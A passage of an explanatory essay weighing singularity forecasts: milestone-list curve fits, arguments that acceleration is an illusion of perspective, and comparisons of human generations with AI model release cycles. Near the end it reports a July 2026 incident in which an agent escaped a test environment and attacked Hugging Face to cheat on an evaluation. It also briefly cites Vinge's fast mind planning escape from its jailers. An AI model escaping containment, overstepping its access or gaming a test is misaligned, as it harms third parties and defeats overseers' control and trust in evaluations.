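| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next milestone (years) | Gap from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
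| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown in 2000 | 17 |

Several of these matches are close, but the formula's gap is more than 40% too long for the first mammals and about a third too short for the first stone tools. Errors this large hardly lower the score, because the gaps range from 45 years to six billion years.

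Continuing the series past the internet gives further milestones in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and then infinitely many before 2029. Deep learning, messenger-RNA vaccines and a large language model could fill the first few places, though a strict critic could say that none of them is as important as agriculture. The formula can't be used to resolve this disagreement because it has no rule for what counts as a milestone.

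The billions of years of data also do very little to fix the date. Moving the singularity by twenty years would change the time between it and an event in 1950 by a quarter. The change would be 8% for the Industrial Revolution and negligible for the dinosaurs. The date therefore depends on the last few gaps and on the method. Panov calculated 2004 from his list, while Korotayev calculated 2027 from the same list. Korotayev also mentions Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated 1981 from a different series, and the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated both 1921 and 2025.

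Korotayev is enthusiastic about the fit but does not expect an explosion. He reads the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow over the long term. He compares it to the population hyperbola, which has almost the same singularity date. Actual population growth departed from that curve decades before the date. He thinks the slowdown in technology and the economy has also already begun, and gives 1973 as the turning point for population and output.

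The link between population growth and the shrinking gaps may be causal. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps shrank by a similar factor. If more people produce more breakthroughs, as Kremer argued, both curves should accelerate together, and a break in one should eventually appear in the other. This supports Korotayev's reading over Kurzweil's, at least while people do the inventing. The population argument can't explain why the same curve also fits milestones from before humans existed.

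### Modis's S-curve

Modis had looked at the same data and decided against a singularity before Kurzweil used them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The complexity that each one adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap after it:

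ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I the common importance and ΔT the gap.

Modis plotted ΔC against each milestone's position in the list and fitted two curves. The first was an exponential. Because each step along the axis is one milestone, the gaps on this curve shrink by a fixed factor, which is essentially Korotayev's hyperbola in another form. The second was a bell curve, the growth rate of an S-curve, on which the gaps shrink to a minimum and then lengthen. The bell curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and put the peak rate of change around 1990. In 2006 he wrote that the data were too uncertain to take the difference between the fits seriously.

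The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) observed that none of the exponential's five milestones had appeared, and took this as support for the S-curve.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis adds AI to his milestones, ranks it with the internet and dates it to 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast. A new fit to fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire puts the next one between 2050 and 2052 and another between 2085 and 2092. Modis regards this as further evidence that the world is at the peak of change. In 2002 he placed that peak just before the internet, but he now places it between the internet and AI.

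By his own dates, the last three gaps between milestones are 50, 45 and 28 years, so they are still shrinking. The newest gap is almost exactly halfway between the 38 years his S-curve gave and the 17 years from Korotayev's hyperbola. One gap isn't enough to decide between the two curves, especially when the forecaster also chooses what counts as a milestone.

S-curves are hard to fit before growth has clearly slowed, as two fits in Modis's 2012 chapter show. One, to world population since the time of Christ, gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. The other put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans are now online. Modis is right that nothing grows for ever, but that helps little in predicting where growth will stop. Even if the world is at the midpoint of his S-curve, as much change is still to come as has already happened.

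### What counts as one event

All these charts depend heavily on the assumption that their milestones are equally important. Modis defended it by arguing that events which make a very short list must be roughly comparable. But his formula implies that the cluster of inventions around 1950 added more than forty million times as much complexity as the origin of life, because the next milestone came so much sooner. There is no separate measure of complexity to check this against.

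How the dates are grouped matters just as much. Modis started with 302 dates from thirteen lists and sorted them into bins that got wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each bin caught one cluster. The clusters became his 28 "canonical" milestones. He said the bunching was already visible on ordinary charts. But if bins widen by a constant factor going back in time and each supplies one milestone, the gaps between milestones will widen by about the same factor, whatever happened in history.

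One canonical milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the first vertebrates, land plants, insects, amphibians, trees and reptiles. Sagan's list has seven entries for these, spread over 240 million years. The transistor and the internet are separate milestones, although they are only 45 years apart. Splitting the older milestone or merging the two recent ones would make the curve less dramatic.

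Modis noticed that Sagan's choice of events seemed to depend on the units of his calendar. A day in the calendar stands for about 41 million years, and for much of December Sagan names one event a day, so those gaps are all about 40 million years. A second stands for about 475 years, and for the final seconds of the year he names roughly one event a second. The gaps are nearly constant within each stretch and shrink abruptly when Sagan changes units.

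Whoever compiles a timeline also chooses where it starts. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and began with the Milky Way. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a separate pattern of slowing development in the first few billion years of the universe, so a timeline that included more milestones from those years would begin with lengthening gaps.

The curve depends only on the milestones' dates, so swapping their labels does not change it. The version of Modis's list that Korotayev analysed puts techniques for starting fire at 19,200 years ago and agriculture at 11,000 years ago. Modis's 2012 version swaps the two.

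Human culture has clearly sped up. The last thousand years were more eventful than the million years after the first stone tools, under any reasonable grouping of milestones. But one could still sensibly describe the acceleration as an exponential, a hyperbola or a few large jumps.

### How independent the lists are

Defenders reply that many lists, made by different people for different purposes, show the same pattern. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are weak support for this. According to Modis, one was the average of thirteen others. Another was Modis's own, which he compiled after studying the rest. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied a list without dates, and Modis added them. One timeline came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet.

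The most recent milestones determine the date of the singularity, but they have the least support. Modis wrote in 2002 that he had added his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covered it. The gaps of 50 and 45 years at the end of the series therefore rest largely on Modis's judgment.

For his 2025 paper, Modis wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions to a list he had shown them. He also included 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. These are hardly independent evidence, because ChatGPT was trained on existing timelines.

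Panov's list is much better evidence. Korotayev found that Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Panov used mostly Russian sources, while Modis used works in English. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists, and the lists look quite different for most of the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev had "lots of complaints" about the choice and dating of events, but the agreement between the two fitted curves persuaded him to take them seriously.

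The agreement shows that the pattern doesn't depend only on Modis's choices, but the two lists have more in common than their bibliographies suggest. For the last two thousand years, both follow the usual periods of European history, including the fall of Rome, the Renaissance and the age of steam. Panov took several earlier revolutions from the boundaries between geological eras and periods, and those intervals also tend to get shorter towards the present. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 and a final one in the 1990s, which helps to explain why their singularity dates are only two years apart.

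The differences between the lists are also a problem for the defenders, because if two largely different sets of events produce the same curve, the curve may come from how people write such lists. A fairer test would define a milestone first, then ask people who did not know the test's purpose to find every event that fit the definition.

### Kurzweil's dates today

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil based his date of 2045 mainly on an extrapolation of computer hardware and a guess about how much machine computation would transform society. He did not take it from the milestone chart, so the flaws in the lists weaken his claim about a universal law more than they weaken his forecast.

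Kurzweil kept the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). PrometheusRoot's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a summary of the book, gives his dates as 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, with tiny robots linking brains to computers in between. The book still uses the law of accelerating returns, but the argument now relies on the falling price of computation. According to Live Forever Club's notes on the book, also titled *The Singularity is Nearer*, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, whereas evolution added roughly a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years. At that steady doubling rate, computing per dollar would grow about 55,000-fold from 2024 to 2045, a large but finite increase.

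Hardware is behind Kurzweil's original schedule. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* compares his 2005 projection for 2023 with his later data and finds that a thousand dollars bought about a hundredth of the computing he had expected. At one doubling every sixteen months, it would take almost nine years to make up the difference, but Kurzweil still predicts the singularity for 2045.

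## Why skeptics call the steepness an illusion of perspective

Kurzweil treats the present as an unusual moment in history. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterward turns explosive. Skeptics answer that people could have written the same thing at almost any other date, because how steep the curve looks depends on when the observer is looking.

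The phrase "illusion of perspective" covers four different arguments, which writers often conflate, though a person can accept any one and reject the others. The first is that a steady exponential looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point along it. The second is that a chart measuring time backwards from the present can make the rate of change appear to become infinite at the present. The third is that people remember, and history books record, more of the recent past than of the distant past. The fourth is that the greatest changes may already be over, in which case a curve that seems to be accelerating is levelling out.

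### An exponential has no knee

Suppose that a quantity starts at 100 in 1826 and grows by 3% a year for two centuries.

| Years into the century | 1826 to 1926 | 1926 to 2026 | Share of the century's final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,922 | 5% |
| 25 | 209 | 4,024 | 11% |
| 50 | 438 | 8,425 | 23% |
| 75 | 918 | 17,641 | 48% |
| 100 | 1,922 | 36,936 | 100% |

Each number for the later century is 19.2 times the number beside it, so the two columns produce identical charts when each vertical axis is scaled to its largest value. To someone in 1926, the quantity seems to have grown slowly for decades and then shot up, adding half of its current size in the last 23 years or so. Someone in 2026 sees the same pattern, but the rise seen in 1926 now lies along the bottom twentieth of the chart.

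The proof takes one line. If the quantity after t years is e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, then moving the date forward by s years gives

e^(g(t + s)) = e^(gs) × e^(gt)

The factor e^(gs) doesn't depend on t, so moving along the curve only multiplies its height by a constant, as rescaling the vertical axis would.

Readers can still point to a knee on any printed chart, but it moves when the chart changes. The knee can be defined as the point where the line on a square chart climbs at 45 degrees. With 3% growth and a hundred years on the horizontal axis, it comes about 37 years before the right-hand edge. It falls in 1889 on the chart that ends in 1926, and in 1989 on the chart that ends in 2026. On a square chart of the full two centuries, it falls in 1966.

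Modis made this objection to the knee in Kurzweil's curve in 2012, noting that the apparent bend moves with the vertical scale and disappears on a logarithmic one. He also thought von Neumann had understood the point, because in Ulam's account progress only "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. This is weak evidence of von Neumann's view, since it relies on one word in Ulam's summary of a conversation.

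The argument shows that a steady exponential has no special date of its own. The growth is still real, since the quantity in the table added about nineteen times as much in the second century as in the first. In the 2006 reply that used the Arpanet example, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but he cared about the level it had reached. For AI, his threshold was the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he put at 10^16 calculations per second. A threshold like that can give an exponential an important date, but finding the date requires an estimate of the brain's computing power as well as the curve.

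Modis tried to find such dates too. He suggested that the knee of American oil production came in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses. The country had by then extracted about 7% of the oil it ever would, according to his S-curve. Shale drilling has since pushed output to record levels, which his curve did not allow for. But the year when cars replaced horses would matter under any estimate of the ceiling.

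People also disagree about whether absolute or proportional change matters more. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on Felten's Princeton CITP article, argued that people mostly notice proportions. Replacing a clerk who needs a minute per ledger entry with a machine that makes a hundred entries a second is a huge change, but adding another hundred operations a second to a computer that already does billions makes no visible difference. If Kenny is right, steady exponential growth should feel steady, and the curve's flat past and steep future would mean little.

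### Infinity at the edge of the chart

The best-known dispute about perspective began with a half-serious blog post, Kevin Drum's *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005). Drum agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines but objected to one chart, a version of the milestone chart from the previous section. It plots the gap after each event against the event's age, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

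Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before his book came out. Drum extended it to the previous month and found that inventions as important as the telephone or the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why, in that case, the singularity was still forty years away.

The week follows from the slope of the line. On the chart, each gap is roughly half the age of the event before it. An event from 10,000 years ago has a successor 5,000 years later, and an event from two weeks ago has one a week later. If T is the date from which the chart-maker counts ages, then an event in year t has the age T − t, and the number of events per year is about

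2/(T − t)

This is the hyperbola C/(t* − t)^n with n equal to 1, and its singularity t* is T, the chart-maker's present. Zero years before the present is infinitely far away on a logarithmic axis, so the line can continue forever without reaching today.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, turned Drum's joke into a general argument in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly wrote that any log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at time zero, which means now. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he too would have concluded that the singularity was happening at that moment. (Franklin had been dead for ten years by then, but another inventor would do.)

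Kelly then made the same claim about ordinary charts, using panels by Philip Winston. The first panel shows a curve that turns vertical in thirty years' time. When Winston adds another ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve turns vertical at the new edge. The panels show that the curve has no fixed knee. This is a separate point from the one about the log-log chart, but Kelly treats them as the same.

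His statement about log-log graphs is too broad. If the gap between milestones has been halving every ten years and is now one year, it was two years a decade ago, 1.07 years a year ago, and just over one year a month ago. Plotted against age on logarithmic axes, these gaps flatten out as they approach the present, and nothing becomes infinite. A line that stays straight all the way to the present comes from a hyperbola that ends on the chart-maker's date, or from the way the chart-maker collected the events, rather than from exponential progress.

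Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension twice, first in an email that Drum printed and then in the reply to Kelly, where he called it "utterly invalid". He said a straight line can be extended only if calendar time is on a linear axis, and then only after checking that nothing will stop the growth. For forecasting, he preferred another chart in his book, which shows how long inventions such as the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use. He wrote that the log-log charts were meant only to show that change had sped up.

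Kurzweil was right about the extension, but his defence also limits what the chart can show. Kelly's essay identifies it as "Countdown to Singularity", yet by Kurzweil's own rule it can't be used to predict a future event. It shows past acceleration only if the list of events is about equally complete for every period.

Franklin's imaginary chart depends on the same condition. If he had used Modis's modern list and stopped in 1800, his last milestone would have been the Industrial Revolution, and the one before it the printing press, more than three centuries earlier. For the gaps between milestones to keep shrinking to a few years, he would have needed recent milestones that later writers dropped, perhaps the hot-air balloon and his own lightning rod. Kelly assumed that Franklin would have listed such things.

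### Lists that thin out with age

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built his own list of milestones and then explained why readers should distrust it. He ended the series at 2040, took a human lifetime to be eighty years and counted backwards in powers of two. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040. Agriculture followed at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, the start of the Industrial Revolution at four, the first commercial computers at one, and the World Wide Web and the personal computer at half a lifetime. He allowed each date an error of about 10%, roughly a thousand years for agriculture and 32 for the Industrial Revolution.

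Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, then admitted that he would very much like to see the end of the series and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who dates European printing to 1444, the European discovery of America to 48 years later, and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540.

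He proposed that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to spans of time that double in length the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much room as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. A history book written this way will always seem to describe an accelerating world.

Suppose a writer keeps three events for every tenfold span of age, so that three come from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is about 2.15 times as old as the one that followed it.

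| Age of the event (years) | Gap to the next event (years) | Date for a writer in 1500 | Date for a writer in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,358 | 8500 BC | 8000 BC |
| 4,642 | 2,487 | 3140 BC | 2640 BC |
| 2,154 | 1,154 | 650 BC | 150 BC |
| 1,000 | 536 | 500 | 1000 |
| 464 | 249 | 1036 | 1536 |
| 215 | 115 | 1285 | 1785 |
| 100 | 54 | 1400 | 1900 |
| 46 | 25 | 1454 | 1954 |
| 22 | 12 | 1478 | 1978 |
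| 10 | 5 | 1490 | 1990 |

The gap is always about 54% of the age. If the series continues, its gaps add up to the time between the first event and the writer's own day, so the singularity falls in the year of writing, whether that is 1500 or 2000. The writer in 1500 would have good candidates for the last few rows, including the Gutenberg Bible of about 1455 and Columbus's voyage of 1492.

This can happen even if the pace of invention is constant. If one important invention had appeared every year for 10,000 years, the writer would keep three of the 9,000 more than 1,000 years old and three of the 90 between 10 and 100 years old, so an invention from the more recent period would be a hundred times more likely to make the list.

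The 54% is also close to the figure for the real milestone lists, in which each gap takes up about half the time left before the fitted singularity. The dates match less well. Korotayev's fits put the singularity in 2027 and 2029, almost thirty years after the lists end, whereas the simplest memory rule would put it at the time of writing. The mismatch may arise simply because compilers are slow to count recent events as milestones.

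Modis has argued both sides of this question. In his 2012 chapter he asked whether there might be no acceleration at all on a large scale. A woman had told him that he should have listed Facebook because it was just as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years. In 2025 he repeated the passage and partly answered it. He thought the few most important milestones of the past 700,000 years would probably survive the passage of time, and his fits depended mainly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any of the greatest.

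This deals with old events that people have forgotten but not recent ones they overrate. The historian of 1525 had lost nothing important from the previous eighty years, but he could not know which events would still seem important later. Modis ranked AI with the internet only two years after the date he gave it. A better test would use old chronologies. If the entries in a timeline printed in 1800 cluster near 1800, and those in one from 1900 cluster near 1900, then memory accounts for at least part of the pattern.

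### Growth rates and fixed dates

A real hyperbola behaves differently, because its singularity falls on the same date for every observer. If a quantity follows C/(2100 − t), its growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left until 2100, or 0.5% in 1900, 1% in 2000 and 2% in 2050. Its doubling time is half the number of years left, so it falls from 100 years to 50 to 25 on those dates. Observers in 1900, 2000 and 2050 who knew the formula could each measure the growth rate, divide 1 by it to get the number of years left, and arrive at 2100.

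When growth is really exponential, the same calculation gives a date for the singularity that gets later as time passes. At a steady 3% a year, 1 divided by the growth rate is always about 33 years. An observer in 1926 who mistook the curve for a hyperbola would expect the singularity around 1959, and one in 2026 would expect it around 2059. Kelly's title accurately describes this mistake.

Two estimates of the singularity date made a few decades apart can therefore show which kind of growth is occurring, because the date stays fixed if growth is hyperbolic and moves one year later each year if growth is exponential. For world population, the date has moved back even faster than that since von Foerster's fit. The growth rate of about 2% in the 1960s implied a date in the 2010s, while today's rate of a little under 1% implies one in the twenty-second century.

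Measured growth rates also escape the arguments about axes and memory. A growth rate compares two counts on two dates, and a historian in the year 3000 who has the same census figures will get the same percentage for the 1960s. If growth really rose from 0.001% a year to 1%, as Christiano pointed out to Felten, no choice of chart could have produced the rise. Skeptics can still question the figures, since the oldest ones are partly guesses. They can also question the measure. (Some measures of AI ability reach infinity harmlessly, once a system can pass every test behind them.)

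### Whether the greatest change came earlier

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued that there had already been a singularity and people had missed it. His mother was born in a small Kentucky town, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city, thirty miles away. She knew of the tenor Enrico Caruso from newspapers, then heard his voice on a record. The telephone, radio, the car and television followed. She flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding, and two weeks before she died, her daughter phoned her from Thailand.

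Bisson placed this life on an S-curve of progress that began about 500 years ago with printing and the voyages to America, rose steeply around 1900 and has been flattening ever since. He saw the iPod as an improved Victrola (an early record player) and the Boeing 777 as an improved DC-3. He expected people born after the steep part to die in a world much like the one they were born into.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) compared his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. In those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the arrival of the information age and the contraceptive pill. He added that charts of productivity, which turn sharply upwards around 1750, reflect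 the spread of capitalism and should not be confused with technological progress.

Neither writer measured the pace of change, and lists of inventions are no more reliable as evidence in their arguments than in Kurzweil's charts. One reader of Nordmann's article, who at first agreed with him, tried to list what had changed since about 1957. He changed his mind as the list grew to more than a hundred items, including pacemakers, MRI scanners, cash machines, container shipping and satellite navigation. Another reader noticed that the article's illustration showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

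The conclusion also depends on whether one counts differences or ratios. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 children die young. An 80% fall in deaths saves 160 of them, and a second 80% fall saves 32, because only 40 deaths remain to prevent. The two falls are equal as percentages, but the first, in the grandmother's century, saves five times as many lives.

Bisson's S-curve fits some technologies well, such as airliners, which are no faster now than they were in the 1960s. But the curve fits computing badly, and his prediction that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to" now looks wrong. Even if he and Nordmann were right about the twentieth century, a slowdown would not settle what happens once machines do research, because Good's argument does not rely on past acceleration.

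### The opposite mistake

Kurzweil argues that perspective usually makes the future look less steep than it is. He says people hold an "intuitive linear" view of the future because any short piece of an exponential looks like a straight line, so they expect change to continue at its current pace.

Experiments support him on how people handle exponential numbers. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the answers were less than half the correct value, and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it. A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, offers a simple model in which people apply a constant growth factor but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Even with a full fifth, they would expect only about fourfold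 growth where the true growth is a thousandfold. As the title suggests, showing them more of the series doesn't help.

People make a similar mistake about the recent past. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked participants to guess the number of known coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, so they understated the growth by 45.7%.

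How well people estimate exponential growth depends heavily on how it is presented. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated the size of an epidemic that would reach about a million cases. Their median answer was 15,000 when they were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, and 256,000 when almost the same growth was described as a doubling every three days. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found much smaller errors when a series went down instead of up. Milestone charts plot shrinking gaps, so readers may judge them better than they judge a rising line.

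Logarithmic axes can correct people's underestimates of exponential growth or turn them into overestimates. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the pandemic, found that participants badly underestimated growth on linear charts, especially at a late stage of the epidemic, but were nearly accurate on logarithmic ones. A later experiment, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found underestimates on linear charts and overestimates on logarithmic ones, where people also misread the small marks between the main values. A reader of Kurzweil's charts could therefore expect too much growth or too little, depending on the axes.

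These results concern people who misjudge growth that really is exponential. They can't show that technology grows that way, and people who correct for the bias can overestimate how fast it will advance. Kurzweil recalls a conference in 2003 where James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that they would be available in five to ten years. More than twenty years later, there are very effective weight-loss drugs, but they work mainly by reducing appetite, and Watson's deadline is still decades away.

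### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman accepts the point about perspective but still expects rapid change. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that living through it would probably feel manageable. Exponential progress is one smooth curve, he explained, but it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asked readers to compare how a forecast of nearly human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how ordinary the five years since had felt. People soon get used to a machine that writes a beautiful paragraph, he wrote, and start asking when it will write a novel.

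Kelly had made a related argument in 2006, which he considered his most important. He thought that people inside a great transition can't perceive it. He illustrated this with a story about early humans around a campfire, in which one announces that they are all talking and another asks, "What do you mean TALKING?" On this view, a lack of drama isn't evidence that little is happening, so perspective can hide a real change as well as create the illusion of one.

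Parts of Altman's essay don't fit the smooth curve. He wrote that AI was already helping to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and that researchers might manage a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. He also imagined robots that run mines, factories and trucks to build more robots. An exponential looks the same from everywhere only while its growth rate stays constant, and Altman expects the rate to rise. If knowledge had been doubling every ten years, a decade's research in a year would mean it started to double every year, and even a logarithmic chart would show a sharp bend.

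Altman's version is also hard to test. In July 2026 he announced that the singularity had arrived, days after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, the analyst Brian Jackson replies that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. The article observes that if the change is gradual, every new capability can count as another sign that it has arrived. It contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, in which the break would be unmistakable, but Kurzweil had told Kelly twenty years earlier that the singularity "is not a discrete event". If neither man expects a visible break, only measured growth rates can show whether progress is speeding up.

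### Which curves survive

| Argument | What it rules out, if correct | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| An exponential has no knee | The idea that a steady exponential has reached a special date | The exponential itself, thresholds set by something outside the curve, and all super-exponential growth |
| A log-log chart of ages puts infinity at the present | Singularity dates that come from extending such a chart | Hyperbolas fitted to calendar dates, whose singularity can fall in any year |
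| Memory thins out the distant past | Exponential and hyperbolic curves that rest only on lists of milestones | Curves based on counts, such as population, output or the price of computing |
| The greatest change is already over | Any curve of overall progress that is still getting steeper | S-curves, and a new acceleration that begins when machines do the research |

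## Human generations and model generations compared

If machines begin to do research, any acceleration that follows won't depend on people's memories or choice of axes, so the arguments about perspective can't rule it out in advance. The popular reason for expecting this acceleration is the comparison of human generations with model generations.

A careful defender of the argument would compare the time it takes to produce a human researcher with the time it takes to produce an AI model. Producing one researcher takes nine months of pregnancy, about twenty years of upbringing and school, and several more years at university. That researcher has to learn everything from the beginning and will retire after about forty years. A developer can build a new model in months and immediately run thousands of copies with the same skills, which can then help build the next model. On this view, a research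 community of models could grow and improve dozens of times before one group of newborn children grows up.

This argument claims that machine researchers can both increase in number and improve much faster than human researchers, and the claim about numbers is easier to defend.

### From natural selection to software

Vinge's 1993 version of the argument depends on how fast a mind can run simulations, not on how long anyone takes to grow up. He observed that animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can test things only in the real world. People can ask "what if" in their heads, which he thought let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would make a similar leap beyond people.

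Vinge also saw the limits of speed. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that simply runs faster. If such a mind ran a million times faster than its jailers, it could still spend a year planning its escape in about half a minute of their time. But he asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living", and suspected that it would need rewiring as well.

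In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote that people need nine months to create their next generation and then "around 20 years of schooling and parenting" to produce working adults. Each child shares only half of a parent's genome, whereas an AI system could copy itself perfectly or edit its own code. In a scenario he called hypothetical, several AI generations pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions pass in a human lifetime.

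Hendrycks was writing about evolution and was mainly concerned that competition would favour selfish AI systems. Natural selection needs individuals that vary, successors that resemble them, and some variants that spread more than others. He was right to count generations instead of years for this purpose, because selection can act each time one set of individuals replaces another. But the number of generations is a poor measure of the pace of technology, because his fastest generations are copies and small edits of a program, and a copy is no better than the original.

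By 2026 the idea that AI would build better AI was common. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reported in TIME that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argued that automating research is not enough to produce superintelligence. It disputed what it called "almost the default story of AI progress", in which superintelligence soon follows because each generation of models is better than the last at building its successor.

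A blogger gave the popular version of the argument in a 2026 post, *The Singularity Is Near!*, whose title he borrowed from Kurzweil. He expected the singularity in 2029, once millions of machine developers had replaced a few thousand human ones and were getting cleverer with each generation. After looking at the gaps between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 5.3, he wondered whether it might take only one more year. The two Claude launches were about ten weeks apart, but that interval doesn't show how much Opus 4.5 did to build Opus 4.6.

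### The length of a human generation

Geneticists define a generation as the average age at which people conceive their children. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimated it from DNA. Every child has some new mutations, whose number and type depend on the parents' ages. The researchers learned this pattern from 1,247 Icelandic families with parents of known age, then applied it to 25.3 million mutations that had arisen at different times in the past. They estimated that the average generation over the 250,000 years was 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4, and that fathers averaged 30.7 years and mothers 23.2.

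Human generation length was almost 30 years about 38,000 years ago and 25 years at the time of the early civilisations. For the ancestors of today's Europeans and Asians, the long-run average was 20 to 21 years, so the popular figure is not absurd even as a biological estimate.

*Limited role of generation time changes* (2023) raises doubts about the method. It describes a test that calculates past generation times from different types of mutation separately, and concludes that changes in parents' ages explain only part of the change in mutation patterns. If something else was also changing the mutations, some of the rises and falls that Wang and colleagues found may not be real. An average between 25 and 30 years still seems safe, because separate evidence from present-day hunter-gatherers supports it. *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* cites generation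 times of about 32 years for men and 26 for women in those societies.

The twenty years in the popular version, however, measure education, which has little to do with the age at which people have children. Twenty years is too short for a researcher, since Americans typically finish a doctorate at around thirty. But a professor can train dozens of researchers without having any children, and a new graduate may be supervising students within a few years.

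### How often developers release models

The figure for models is harder to determine. The table below lists Anthropic's main models and omits the smaller ones sold alongside them and a limited preview of its Mythos model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of current and retired models, includes dates in the names of many older models. For newer ones it gives an earliest retirement date, which seems to fall exactly one year after launch. One of those dates is 9 June 2027, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Subtracting a year from the earliest retirement dates gives most of the 2026 launch dates in the table.

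| Series | First release | Months since the previous series | Later main releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | | 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 4 | 2.1 (November 2023) |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | 8 | 3.5 (June 2024), revised 3.5 (October 2024), 3.7 (February 2025) |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 14 | 4.1 (August 2025), 4.5 (November 2025), 4.6 (February 2026), 4.7 (April 2026), 4.8 (May 2026) |
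| Claude 5 | June 2026 | 13 | Opus 5 (July 2026), Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

Leaving aside the minor versions of Claude 1, a main Claude model came out about every four months until October 2024, and about every six weeks in the year to November 2026. Yet the time between whole-number versions grew from four months to more than a year. Model generations are therefore getting shorter if every release counts as a generation, but have got longer if only a new series does.

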